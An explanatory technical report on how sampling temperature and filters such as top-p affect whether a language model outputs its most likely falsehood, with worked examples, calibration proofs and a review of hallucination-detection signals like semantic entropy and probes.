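# Sampling temperature and a language model's most likely falsehoods

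## How a language model chooses its words, and how its errors are detected

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text one piece at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every piece that could come next. A separate rule then picks one, either by always taking the most probable piece or by drawing at random. A setting called the sampling temperature, written T, controls how random the draw is. The rule affects whether a factual answer is true. It also affects automatic error detection, because a detector may examine a different answer from the one the user receives.

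A language model produces text in pieces called tokens. A token may be a common word, a fragment of a longer word or a punctuation mark. A model's vocabulary, the full set of tokens it can output, usually has tens of thousands of entries.

### From raw scores to probabilities

An imaginary model must answer the question "What is the capital of Australia?" To keep the arithmetic simple, it has only four possible answers, each a city whose name is one token. The right answer is Canberra, but the model gives the highest raw score to Sydney, which is larger and more famous.

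Raw scores, or logits, can be any number, positive or negative. A formula called the softmax turns them into probabilities. If z_i is the logit of token i, then

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

To compute the probabilities, the model divides every logit by the temperature T, raises the constant e (about 2.718) to each result, then divides each of these numbers by their total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

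| Answer | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 2.0 | 7.39 | 53.2% | 70.4% |
| Canberra | 1.5 | 4.48 | 32.3% | 25.9% |
| Melbourne | 0.5 | 1.65 | 11.9% | 3.5% |
| Perth | −1.0 | 0.37 | 2.6% | 0.2% |

At T = 1, dividing the logits by T leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. At T = 0.5, every logit doubles, and so do the gaps between them, which shifts probability toward the most likely tokens.

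Most answers are longer than one token, so the program appends each chosen token to the text and runs the model again to choose the next. Each token's probability depends on the tokens before it, so an unusual draw near the start changes the probabilities of everything that follows. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If an answer's three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the answer has a probability of 0.36.

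### Greedy decoding, sampling and filters

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. In the example, it produces "Sydney" every time. Programmers also write this rule as T = 0. The formula is undefined at that value because it divides by T, but the notation makes sense because the top token's probability approaches 1 as T approaches 0.

Sampling draws the token in proportion to the probabilities. At T = 1, the imaginary model answers "Sydney" about 53 times in 100 and "Canberra" about 32 times. Sampled answers are therefore wrong about 68% of the time, while greedy decoding always gives the wrong answer, "Sydney".

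Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, gave an influential reason for drawing tokens at random. They generated passages with GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, and found that methods which search for highly probable text produced bland passages that fell into loops. Each repetition of a phrase makes the next repetition more probable. Drawing from the full set of probabilities produced incoherent text because of what they called the unreliable tail: tens of thousands of tokens that are each very improbable but together receive too large a share of the draws.

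Their remedy was top-p, also called nucleus sampling. It keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities together reach p, drops the rest and rescales what remains. With p = 0.9, Sydney and Canberra reach only 85.5%, so top-p keeps Melbourne too and drops Perth. After rescaling, the three cities have about 55%, 33% and 12%. An older filter, top-k, keeps a fixed number of tokens. With k = 2, only Sydney and Canberra remain, at about 62% and 38%. Holtzman and colleagues objected to a fixed number because the right number varies from step to step. A small k makes the text dull when hundreds of words would fit equally well, and a large k lets in nonsense when only one or two fit.

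Both filters remove the lowest-ranked words, which can include a far-fetched error such as Perth. They always keep the top-ranked word, even when it is false, and removing other words raises its probability. With p = 0.5, top-p would keep only Sydney and give the same result as greedy decoding.

The 2019 experiments concerned open-ended text such as stories and news articles. Holtzman and colleagues noted that repetition is less of a problem in tasks where the input tightly limits the output, such as translation. Their argument for randomness therefore does not directly apply to a short factual question, which may have one good answer and no need for variety.

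### What counts as a wrong statement

In this report, a wrong statement is a factual claim that is false, whatever caused it. The literature often uses the broader term "hallucination". *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025), a survey of error detectors, separates failures of factuality from failures of faithfulness. Factuality failures include claims that contradict known facts and claims about things the model has invented. In a faithfulness failure, the output departs from the user's instructions, a supplied document or its own reasoning. A summary that misreports a document is unfaithful, but it is a wrong statement only if what it asserts is false.

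The definition deliberately omits the cause of the error. "Sydney" is equally false whether the model learned a common mistake from its training data, made a plausible guess because it lacked the information, or ranked Canberra first but sampled Sydney by chance. The remedy does depend on the cause. Lowering T can help with the chance error, but if Sydney already ranks first, it makes that answer more frequent.

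### Why T = 0 does not always repeat

On real servers, the same question often produces different text even under greedy decoding, which involves no random draw. Anthropic's *Method*, a reference page for the company's Ruby software library, warns that results at a temperature of 0.0 are not fully deterministic. In *Inconsistent Gemini Output with Identical Input*, a post on Google's developer forum, Devi_Kathirvel reported that 2 of 10 identical requests to Google's Gemini model at T = 0 returned different, incorrect results. This is one user's anecdote about a task with an image, so it does not establish a general rate. Fixing the random seed, the number that starts the random draws, does not guarantee identical output from Google's models either. LangChain, a software library for building on language models, describes the seed as a best effort.

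*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, gives the most detailed explanation, which begins with rounding. Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change a sum. For example, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10^20 from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

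Thinking Machines traced the variation in a language model's output to the way a server groups many users' requests into batches. The size of the batch changes the order in which the processor adds numbers, so other people's traffic slightly alters the logits for one user's question. If two tokens are nearly tied for first place, this can swap them, and the texts can diverge from that token on. Many engineers had blamed the graphics processors, whose parallel parts may finish in an unpredictable order. But when a language model produces text, given exactly the same set of requests, the computation returns exactly the same numbers.

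To measure the effect, the company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at T = 0. It received 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The company then rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 texts came out the same. The new routines were slower. In a speed test with a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds and the improved repeatable version took 42.

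This variation is much smaller than the variation from sampling. In the Feynman case, the first split changed the wording but not the fact, since Queens is part of New York City. But when a true and a false answer are almost tied, the greedy answer may depend on how busy the server is.

### What users actually receive

Developers usually access commercial models through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. If the API accepts a temperature setting, the provider's default applies unless the developer changes it. The defaults have long been well above 0. In *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Renze and Guven (2024) list a default of 0.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 1.0 for GPT-4, and add that OpenAI explained neither the values nor the change. In February 2026, Anthropic's reference page gave a default of 1.0 on a scale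 from 0 to 1 and recommended values near 0 for analytical and multiple-choice tasks.

Anthropic has since removed the setting from its newer models. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists the removal of temperature, top-p and top-k in its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* for Claude Opus 4.7 and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* for Claude Sonnet 5. In its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, current in December 2026, Anthropic instructs developers to omit all three parameters, and some values produce an error. According to *Claude Fable 5.1*, a model card from Amazon's cloud service AWS, the preceding model requires temperature to be 1.0 or unset and top-p to be 0.99 or unset. Sampling with these values is close to a plain draw from the model's own probabilities. OpenAI's o1 and o3 similarly reject both a temperature and a seed,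 according to Pramana, a third-party tool that sends test prompts to model APIs.

A developer who uses such a model cannot request the greedy answer. The newest models add more randomness because they can generate reasoning before they answer, and on Claude Fable 5.2 developers cannot switch this reasoning off. The reasoning is also sampled token by token, and a different draw partway through may lead to a different conclusion. The chance of "Canberra" therefore depends on many earlier draws as well as on the softmax at the final word.

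### Signals that an answer may be wrong

Looking up every answer is slow, and often there is no source to check. Researchers have therefore developed detection signals, which are scores meant to separate wrong answers from right ones using only the model itself. Kang and colleagues explicitly state the assumption behind these signals: a model that lacks knowledge tends to produce a plausible guess, accompanied by some trace of uncertainty.

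The simplest trace is the probability of the answer. Since a product of many small numbers is awkward to handle, researchers add logarithms instead:

log P(answer | question) = Σ_j log P(token j | question, earlier tokens)

For the three-token answer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the sum of natural logarithms is −1.02. Length alone lowers the total, so a common variant divides it by the number of tokens, which gives −0.34 here. A lower value marks an answer as more suspicious. One weakness is that a true answer can look more suspicious than a false one, as in the Australian example, where "Canberra" has a probability of 32% and "Sydney" 53%.

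Wording causes another difficulty. "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" make the same claim, yet the model assigns each its own probability. Semantic entropy deals with this by grouping answers according to meaning. The detector samples several answers to one question, and a second program, often a model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, sorts them into groups. If p_c is the share of samples in group c, then

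semantic entropy = −Σ_c p_c ln p_c

Suppose ten samples contain "Sydney" five times, "Canberra" three times and "Melbourne" twice, however worded. The semantic entropy is 1.03. If all ten samples say "Sydney", it is 0, the lowest possible value, so this measure doesn't detect a wrong answer that appears in every sample. Kang and colleagues give a version that averages −ln P(c) over the groups and takes P(c) from the model's token probabilities. The version that uses each answer's share of the samples needs only the texts, so it works with any API that samples.

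A detector can also prompt the model to evaluate its own output. In the P(True) method, the detector prompts the model with its answer and a question about whether that answer is correct, then reads the probabilities of the tokens "True" and "False". A variant prompts the model for a confidence score from 0 to 100. Kang and colleagues caution that self-checks may inherit the model's biases. For example, whatever led a model to rank Sydney first may also lead it to rate that answer as correct.

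A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations to tell true statements from false ones. Activations, also called hidden states, are the long lists of numbers that each layer produces while the model processes text. A researcher trains the probe on activations from statements already labelled true or false. The simplest probe computes σ(w·h + b), where h is the list of activations, w and b are learned from the labelled statements, and σ is a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1. A probe requires labelled data and access to the model's activations, and a probe trained on one subject may do worse on another.

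An answer's probability applies only to that answer, whereas semantic entropy applies to the question and stays the same whichever of the ten samples the user receives.

### Scoring a detector with AUROC

Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

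Suppose a detector gives two wrong answers the scores 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Pairing each wrong answer with each right one gives six pairs. The detector correctly scores the wrong answer higher in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

Computing AUROC doesn't require choosing an alarm threshold, so it can be used to compare detectors with different scales. However, it averages over all errors. In the example, the detector ranks one error correctly in every pair and the other in only two pairs out of three, a difference that can't be seen from the overall AUROC of 0.83.

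Kang and colleagues tested many signals on 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, using Llama 3 8B, a small open model that Meta released in 2024. A probe called SAPLMA scored 0.850, semantic entropy 0.799 and P(True) 0.727. On 1,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, the same signals scored 0.815, 0.699 and 0.654. The probe had the advantage of labelled training data. All three signals did better than guessing on both sets but still misranked a considerable share of pairs.

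Such scores apply to the answers that the researchers examined. In the Australian example, a detector that checks the greedy answer checks "Sydney", but at T = 1 about 47 users in 100 will read something else, and about 32 of those 47 will read the correct answer. Does sampling really help a model avoid the falsehood it ranks first, and does a warning about the greedy answer still apply to the sampled answer that a user receives?

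## What raising the temperature does to one right answer and one wrong one

When a model ranks a falsehood first, sampling gives the true answer some chance of appearing. A higher temperature raises that chance only up to a point, and it makes the model less reliable on questions where it ranks the truth first. Both effects follow from the softmax formula and are easiest to see in an answer the model produces in a single step, such as a one-token city name or the letter of a multiple-choice option.

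### Which options gain

Let p_i be the probability of option i at T = 1, and let b stand for 1/T. As Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, explain, these probabilities are enough to work out the softmax at any other temperature, without the logits. Each option's new probability is proportional to p_i^b:

p_i(T) = p_i^b / Σ_j p_j^b

At T = 0.5, b is 2. The formula then squares every probability and rescales the results so they add up to 1, as the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka shows in a worked example. At T = 2, it takes square roots instead, which brings the ratio between any two probabilities closer to 1.

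Taking logarithms and differentiating shows which options gain:

ln p_i(T) = b ln p_i − ln Σ_j p_j^b

The slope of this expression in b is ln p_i − m. Here m = Σ_j p_j(T) ln p_j, the average log-probability when each option counts in proportion to its current probability. Since b falls as T rises, the slope in T has the opposite sign:

d ln p_i(T) / dT = (m − ln p_i) / T²

*Automatic Calibration for Membership Inference Attack on Large Language Models* (2025) derives the same formula with logits in place of log-probabilities. Raising the temperature therefore makes an option more likely exactly when its log-probability is below the current average.

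In the Australian example, the average log-probability at T = 1 is −1.05, which corresponds to a probability of 35%. Sydney, at 53%, is above the average, so its probability falls as the temperature rises. Canberra, at 32.3%, is just below it, so its probability rises at first, peaking at 32.5% near T = 1.2, and then declines as Melbourne and Perth take a larger share.

Raising the temperature lowers the probability of any option whose logit is above the probability-weighted average. The most likely option has the highest logit, so it always loses probability unless all the options are tied, in which case temperature changes nothing.

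As T rises from near 0, every lower-ranked option gains probability at first, and it can switch to losing probability at most once. Near T = 0 the top option has almost all the probability, so m is close to that option's log-probability and above all the others. Mattei and Loureiro show that the slope of m in b is a variance, which is never negative, so m falls as T rises. It can therefore pass a given option's log-probability only once. The option gains probability before that point and loses it afterward. Some very improbable options never start losing probability, because m never falls below the unweighted average of all the log-probabilities.

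Changing the temperature never changes which answer is more likely, because the larger of two probabilities stays larger when both are raised to the same positive power. So if the falsehood is more likely than the truth at T = 1, it is more likely at every temperature. The two probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so the smaller one, the truth's, is always below one half.

Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, found a similar pattern in whole answers to coding, mathematics and reasoning problems. They typically drew 1,500 samples per question from each of four open models, at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. For almost every question, the success rate either starts at 1 at T = 0 and falls, or starts at 0, rises to a single peak and then falls. The single-step derivation does not guarantee this pattern for long answers. The method also partly builds in the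 single peak, because the fitted curves can have only one, although Orly and colleagues report seeing no sign of a second in the data. The limit of one half does not apply to whole answers, because many different texts can lead to the same right result.

### Three questions at four temperatures

How much a higher temperature can raise the probability of the right answer depends on how far that probability starts below the main wrong answer's. Each of the three invented questions below has one right answer, one main wrong answer and ten other wrong answers that share the remaining probability equally. The table gives the chance of each outcome.

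| Question | Answer | T = 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 0% | 20% | 30% | 24% |
| A | Main wrong | 100% | 80% | 60% | 33% |
| A | Ten stray | 0% | 0.2% | 10% | 43% |
| B | Right | 0% | 0.01% | 1% | 7% |
| B | Main wrong | 100% | 99.99% | 98% | 70% |
| B | Ten stray | 0% | 0.001% | 1% | 22% |
| C | Right | 100% | 99.7% | 90% | 50% |
| C | Main wrong | 0% | 0.3% | 5% | 12% |
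| C | Ten stray | 0% | 0.03% | 5% | 38% |

In A, the falsehood is twice as probable as the truth at T = 1. Temperature raises this ratio to the power b, so it is 4 to 1 at T = 0.5 and 1.4 to 1 at T = 2. Raising the temperature brings the truth's probability closer to the falsehood's, but the truth's probability peaks at just over 30% near T = 1.05. It falls to 24% by T = 2 because the combined probability of the stray answers has risen to 43%.

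B is a falsehood to which the model assigns high probability. Raising the temperature from T = 1 to T = 2 lowers its probability by about 28 percentage points, but only 6 of those points go to the correct answer. The rest go to other falsehoods. The correct answer's probability peaks at about 10% near T = 4.3, where the other falsehoods together have about 60%.

The truth peaks at a higher temperature in B than in A because m has to fall further to reach a lower log-probability. Orly and colleagues saw a comparable trend. On a set of difficult questions about what characters in a story believe, the average temperature at which a question's success rate peaked rose with difficulty for all four models. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B, the average rose from 0.93 to 1.50. On mathematics problems, it rose for three of the four models. These averages leave out questions that peak very close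 to T = 0.

Now suppose that a test has 12 questions like A, 8 like B and 80 like C. The expected number of right answers is:

| T | From 12 A | From 8 B | From 80 C | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 79.7 | 82% |
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.1 | 72.0 | 76% |
| 2 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 40.4 | 44% |

A little randomness improves accuracy in this test, and the best setting is near T = 0.55. At low temperatures, an option's chance of being sampled depends mainly on the ratio of its probability to the top option's, raised to the power b. The second-ranked answer has a ratio of 1/2 in A, 1/18 in C and 1/98 in B. At T = 0.5, these become 1/4, 1/324 and 1/9,604. Sampling at a low temperature therefore rarely changes the answer unless the top two options are close, and in this test the greedy answer is wrong whenever they are. At T = 0.5, the gain on one A question offsets the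 losses on 59 C questions. At T = 1, it offsets the losses on only three, and accuracy drops below the greedy score.

Gains on some problems can offset losses on others in an average. Renze and Guven found that mean accuracy stayed roughly level from T = 0 to T = 1, even on exams where the results for individual problems changed.

### When greedy choice is best

The two-point gain depends on the strong assumption that whenever the model gives one answer a 60% probability and another 30%, the 30% answer is right. This would not hold for a calibrated model, whose probabilities match its real chances of being right. For such a model, greedy choice is the best possible rule.

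To prove it, take all the questions on which the model has the same probabilities p_1, …, p_n. Calibration means that option 1 is right on a share p_1 of these questions, option 2 on a share p_2, and so on. Any rule for choosing, random or not, picks option i with some probability q_i. The share of questions it gets right is

Σ_i q_i p_i ≤ max_i p_i

The left side is an average of the p_i, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. It equals the largest only if the rule always picks a top-ranked option, as greedy decoding does. The same argument applies to every other set of probabilities, so it holds for all the questions together.

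For a calibrated model, raising the temperature also lowers accuracy unless all the options are tied. Accuracy is Σ_i p_i(T) p_i, and its slope in b = 1/T is the covariance between p_i and ln p_i, with each option weighted by p_i(T). Since ln p_i increases with p_i, this covariance is positive except in a tie, when it is zero, so accuracy falls as b falls and T rises.

If a calibrated model has the probabilities of A on each of 100 questions, its first-ranked answer is right on 60 of them, its second on 30 and a stray one on 10. Greedy decoding gets 60 right. Sampling gets about 54 right at T = 0.5, 45 at T = 1 and 28 at T = 2. Sampling gains correct answers on the 30 questions where the truth ranks second, as it does on A, but loses more on the 60 where the truth ranks first.

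If the real success rates replace the p_i, the inequality holds for any model, calibrated or not, so no random rule can beat the best fixed choice. In the test of 100 questions, taking the second-ranked answer whenever the probabilities looked like A or B, and the first-ranked answer otherwise, would get all 100 right. Sampling beats greedy decoding on this test only because greedy decoding makes the wrong fixed choice on the A questions.

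Papagiannis, Grama and Szpankowski (2026), in *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature*, reach a similar conclusion from a different starting point. They look for the sampler with the highest pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. With no other requirement, the best sampler puts all its probability on the single text that scores best under the test of success. Temperature appears in their solution only after they add two constraints: a minimum amount of randomness, and a limit on how improbable the text may be under the original model. The optimal probability of each token is then proportional to

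(p · exp(ηV))^(1/T)

where V measures how promising a partial text is and η sets how much that counts. If η is zero, what remains is ordinary temperature scaling, applied to whole texts. In their analysis, then, randomness serves a requirement for variety and does not by itself make a single answer more accurate.

The proof also depends on how one counts mistakes. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that choosing the most probable option is the best rule under 0–1 loss, which treats every miss as equally bad. This measure is reasonable for a multiple-choice letter but poor for a long text, because a version with one misplaced comma would count as no better than nonsense.

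Whether real models are calibrated depends on their training. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ran more than 650 experiments with models of many sizes. For each question they drew 50 answers at T = 1, grouped them by meaning, and compared the most common answer's share of the 50 with how often that answer was right. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly. This only partly supports the condition in the proof, because the comparison covers only the top answer.

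After later training, a model's probabilities often no longer matched its accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues found many chat models overconfident. Step-by-step reasoning also caused a mismatch, sometimes by making models underconfident. On school mathematics, a base model's most frequent answer was almost always right even when it made up only a modest share of the samples. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured the effect of later training on multiple-choice questions, where a single token decides the answer. Across six open models, instruction tuning combined with the chat format increased the average gap between probability and accuracy by 15.8 percentage points. For Qwen3 4B the gap grew from 4 points to 24, while accuracy rose from 68% to 73%.

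Overconfidence alone does not make sampling better than greedy choice. If training exaggerates a calibrated model's probabilities, as a lower temperature would, the answers keep their ranking and the top answer is still the one most often right. But a question like A then looks more like B, and sampling produces the true answer less often. Greedy choice loses its advantage only where the model misranks the answers to a whole class of questions, as with the A questions in the test.

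### How top-p can remove the truth

With top-p at 0.95 and T = 1, the main falsehood in B has a probability of 98%, so it meets the threshold on its own. The filter drops the truth and the ten stray answers, and every sample is the same wrong answer. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) describes the general flaw that top-p can drop a word with a probability of up to 1 − p just because other words already cover p. After the words "My name", for instance, GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96, so a top-p of 0.95 excludes reasonable continuations such as "was".

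The same filter helps on the other two questions. In C it drops all ten stray answers, which raises the chance of a right answer from 90% to 95%. In A it drops five, and the chance rises from 30% to 32%. Accuracy on the whole test rises from 76% to 80%, although the model now has no chance of answering any of the eight B questions correctly. Average accuracy can therefore improve even when the model makes errors that no amount of resampling will reveal.

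At other temperatures, the result depends on whether temperature or the filter is applied first. According to *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026), three widely used programs for running open models, HuggingFace, vLLM and SGLang, apply temperature first. A fourth, llama.cpp, filters first by default. If temperature comes first, the falsehood's probability in B falls below 95% at about T = 1.2, and the truth can be sampled again. At T = 2, the truth has about a 7% chance. If the filter comes first, it leaves only the falsehood, so the truth cannot be sampled at any temperature.

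The order makes no difference to top-k. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) explains that temperature does not change the tokens' ranking, so the top k are always the same. With k = 2, the truth in B can still be sampled at every temperature above 0.

Raising the temperature enough to let the truth back in also lets in many other tokens. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem* reports that when temperature is applied before top-p, the median number of tokens that top-p keeps grows from 2 at T = 1 to about 90,000 at T = 2. B understates this effect because it has only ten stray answers. Another filter, min-p, keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's, and its median set grew only from 1 to 14 tokens. With a fraction of 0.05, min-p at T = 2 would keep only the falsehood and the truth in B, and the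 truth would have a 9% chance of being sampled.

### One bad draw in a long text

The chance that sampling spoils a text grows with the text's length. Suppose each sampled token has a 0.5% chance of spoiling the text. The chance that none of 200 tokens does so is 0.995^200, or 37%, so the chance that at least one does is 63%. For a 20-token answer, that chance is about 10%.

Temperature has a strong effect on this risk. If each step has one good and one bad option, the figures are:

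| T | Bad draw at one token | At least one in 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0025% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 63% |
| 2 | 6.6% | over 99.99% |

A bad draw doesn't always produce a false statement. It may produce only an odd word, or the model may correct itself in the next sentence. But a single wrong name can lead to a whole paragraph of false detail.

*The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) tests whether a nested expression survives a round trip into text and back. When the temperature of Microsoft's Phi-4 was raised from 0 to 1, its accuracy on expressions five levels deep fell from 34.6% to 12.7%. Its accuracy on expressions two levels deep stayed between 53% and 63% at every temperature. Accumulating errors would produce this pattern, although the individual steps in a deep expression may also be harder.

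The rules for a single token may not hold for a whole text, because software applies the temperature to each token separately. Mattei and Loureiro construct a two-token example in which a higher temperature makes the output less varied. The first token is almost an even choice, 51% to 49%. After the more probable token, the choice of second token is again nearly even, but after the other, one option has a 99% probability. Raising T from 0.1 to 0.5 means the less probable first token is drawn more often, and the entropy of the whole text falls slightly, from 1.08 to 1.05. They leave open how much this matters in real language models.

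A theoretical study of copying deals with long outputs directly. In Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, the task is to repeat a string of N bits. The model's chance of a wrong bit is at most γ at each step. With only two possible bits, a change of temperature is equivalent to a change in γ:

γ' = γ^(1/T) / ((1 − γ)^(1/T) + γ^(1/T))

The chance of at least one error in the copy is then at most Nγ. For 200 bits and a γ of 0.01%, this bound is 2%. For a γ of 0.5%, it is 100%, so only the exact calculation above is useful.

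Their main result is that a model which copies one long string correctly and confidently must fail on another. It builds on an earlier theorem that, under certain technical conditions, changing one token in a long enough prompt barely changes the output probabilities of a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Suppose the model reliably copies a long string α, and let β be the same string with one bit flipped. The probabilities at each step are almost the same for both prompts, so under greedy decoding the model outputs α for both, which is wrong for β.

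Sampling may not prevent this. If the flipped bit shifts each probability by at most ε, the model answers β with something other than α with probability at most N(γ + ε). With 200 bits and both γ and ε at 0.01%, at least 96% of samples repeat the same wrong string. If Nγ is not small, the model no longer copies even α reliably, and it probably fails on β as well. If Nγ is small but Nε is not, the string is too short to predict from the theorem what happens to β.

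Raising the temperature helps little here, because a temperature high enough to correct the one wrong bit will usually spoil at least one of the others. To copy β correctly, the model must draw the improbable bit at one position and the probable bit at the other 199. Suppose, as an approximation, that the improbable bit has the same probability γ at every position. The chance of copying β correctly is then γ(1 − γ)^199, which is at most 0.18%, when γ is 1/200.

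Veličković and colleagues tested the theory on a small Transformer trained to copy strings of up to 16 bits, and on Google's Gemma 3 4B. They compared a string of zeros with the same string ending in a one. As the strings grew longer, the probability of copying the zeros stayed high at most lengths, but the probability of copying the other string fell sharply. Gemma's results were noisier, partly because it was sometimes likely to end its answer early. The theorem shows that such failures exist for long enough strings, but not how often they occur, and it applies to copying rather than recalling facts.

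The study's title refers to perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a model, averaged over its tokens. Its logarithm is the length-adjusted log-probability with the sign reversed. In a long string, one badly predicted bit hardly affects the average. If the model gives 199 bits of the correct string a probability of 99.99% and the flipped bit 0.01%, the average still corresponds to about 95% per token, and it approaches 99.99% as the string grows. The wrong string that the model produces gets an even better score because all its bits are probable.

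## The most likely word, text and meaning, and what many samples recover

When a model answers in a single step, temperature never changes which option is more likely. A longer answer takes many steps and can be worded in many ways, so "the model's most likely answer" can mean three things. It can be the greedy answer, which takes the most probable token at every step; the single most probable text, whose token probabilities have the largest product; or the most probable meaning, which is the claim whose possible wordings have the largest total probability. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) uses the third definition, grouping sampled answers by what they assert and treating the largest group as the model's answer.

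### An example in which they part

Suppose a model answers the question about Australia's capital with one of five texts. It either outputs only "Sydney" or opens with "The capital is" or "It is". After either of these longer openings, it continues with "Canberra" 90% of the time and "Sydney" 10% of the time. For simplicity, each opening counts as one token.

| Text | Opening × continuation | Probability |
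|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.4 × 1 | 0.40 |
| The capital is Canberra | 0.3 × 0.9 | 0.27 |
| It is Canberra | 0.3 × 0.9 | 0.27 |
| The capital is Sydney | 0.3 × 0.1 | 0.03 |
| It is Sydney | 0.3 × 0.1 | 0.03 |

Greedy decoding takes the most probable opening, "Sydney", and gives the wrong answer. "Sydney" is also the most probable text. But the two texts that name Canberra have a combined probability of 54%, against 46% for the three that name Sydney, so the most probable meaning is the true one. Greedy decoding doesn't produce it because the true answer's probability is split between two openings, each less probable than "Sydney".

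Lowering the temperature makes "Sydney" more likely relative to each of the other openings. The share of samples that name Canberra is 54% at T = 1, 52% at T = 0.5 and 39% at T = 0.25, and it approaches zero as T does. A majority vote over many samples therefore gives the right answer only if T is above about 0.42. The vote also fails above about 1.6, because the model then follows the longer openings with "Sydney" too often.

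Even at T = 1, Canberra's lead is so narrow that a reliable vote takes many samples. Canberra wins about 61% of votes with 11 samples, about 79% with 101 and more than 99% with 1,001. At T = 0.25, more samples make the result worse. Canberra wins 22% of votes with 11 samples and 1% with 101.

With a small change to the example, the greedy answer is no longer the most probable text either. Suppose that after "Sydney" the model stops half the time and adds "of course" the other half. Each of these two texts then has a probability of 0.20. Greedy decoding still opens with "Sydney", but the most probable texts are now the two that name Canberra, at 0.27 each.

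On real factual questions, the three seem to differ less. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) put about 1,700 questions to each of three small open models and drew 1,000 answers to each question at T = 1. Averaged over the models, the greedy answer was right on 21.2% of the questions, the most probable sampled text on 22.3% and the most frequent answer on 22.0%. An answer picked at random from the samples was right only 13.3% of the time. Choosing any of the three top answers therefore gains about eight to nine points over a random sample, while the choice among them makes a difference of only about one point. The answers were short names, so there were fewer ways to word the same answer than in the Canberra example.

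### Tempering each token or the whole text

Ordinary software applies the temperature to each token separately. The alternative is to apply it to whole texts, raising the probability of every complete text to the power b = 1/T and rescaling once so the results add up to 1. Researchers call this the power distribution. As T approaches 0, applying the temperature to each token yields the greedy answer, while sampling from the power distribution yields the most probable text.

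The difference lies in the rescaling. For a text x, the two methods give

each token tempered: p(x)^b / (Z_1 × Z_2 × …)

whole texts tempered: p(x)^b / Z

Z_j is the sum of p^b over all the tokens that could come at step j, given the tokens already chosen. Z is the sum of p^b over all complete texts. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the two methods agree only if the product of the Z_j values is the same for every text the model can produce, which is rarely true.

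In the Canberra example at T = 0.5, b is 2. The first-step total is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.34 for every text. The second-step total is 1 after "Sydney", where the model has only one way to continue, and 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 after either longer opening. At the second step, tempering each token divides the Canberra texts' weights by 0.82 and the Sydney text's weight by 1. This raises the Canberra texts' share to 52%, compared with 47% when whole texts are tempered.

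Splitting "Sydney" into two wordings reverses the comparison. The table gives the share of samples that name Canberra.

| Method | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.25 | T near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each token tempered, one or two wordings of "Sydney" | 54% | 52% | 39% | 0% |
| Whole texts tempered, one wording | 54% | 47% | 29% | 0% |
| Whole texts tempered, two wordings | 54% | 64% | 77% | 100% |

The added "of course" doesn't change which claims the model produces or how often it produces each one at T = 1, but it determines whether whole-text tempering favors the truth or the falsehood at low temperatures.

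*Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) shows where this effect enters token by token. To sample from tempered whole texts, a program would have to choose each next token v with a probability proportional to

p(v)^b × H(v)

where H(v) is the sum of p^b over all the ways the text could continue after v. Ordinary tempering leaves out H. At b = 2, H is 1 for an opening with one certain continuation and 0.5 for an opening with two equally likely ones. Whole-text tempering therefore favors openings whose continuations are concentrated in a few probable texts.

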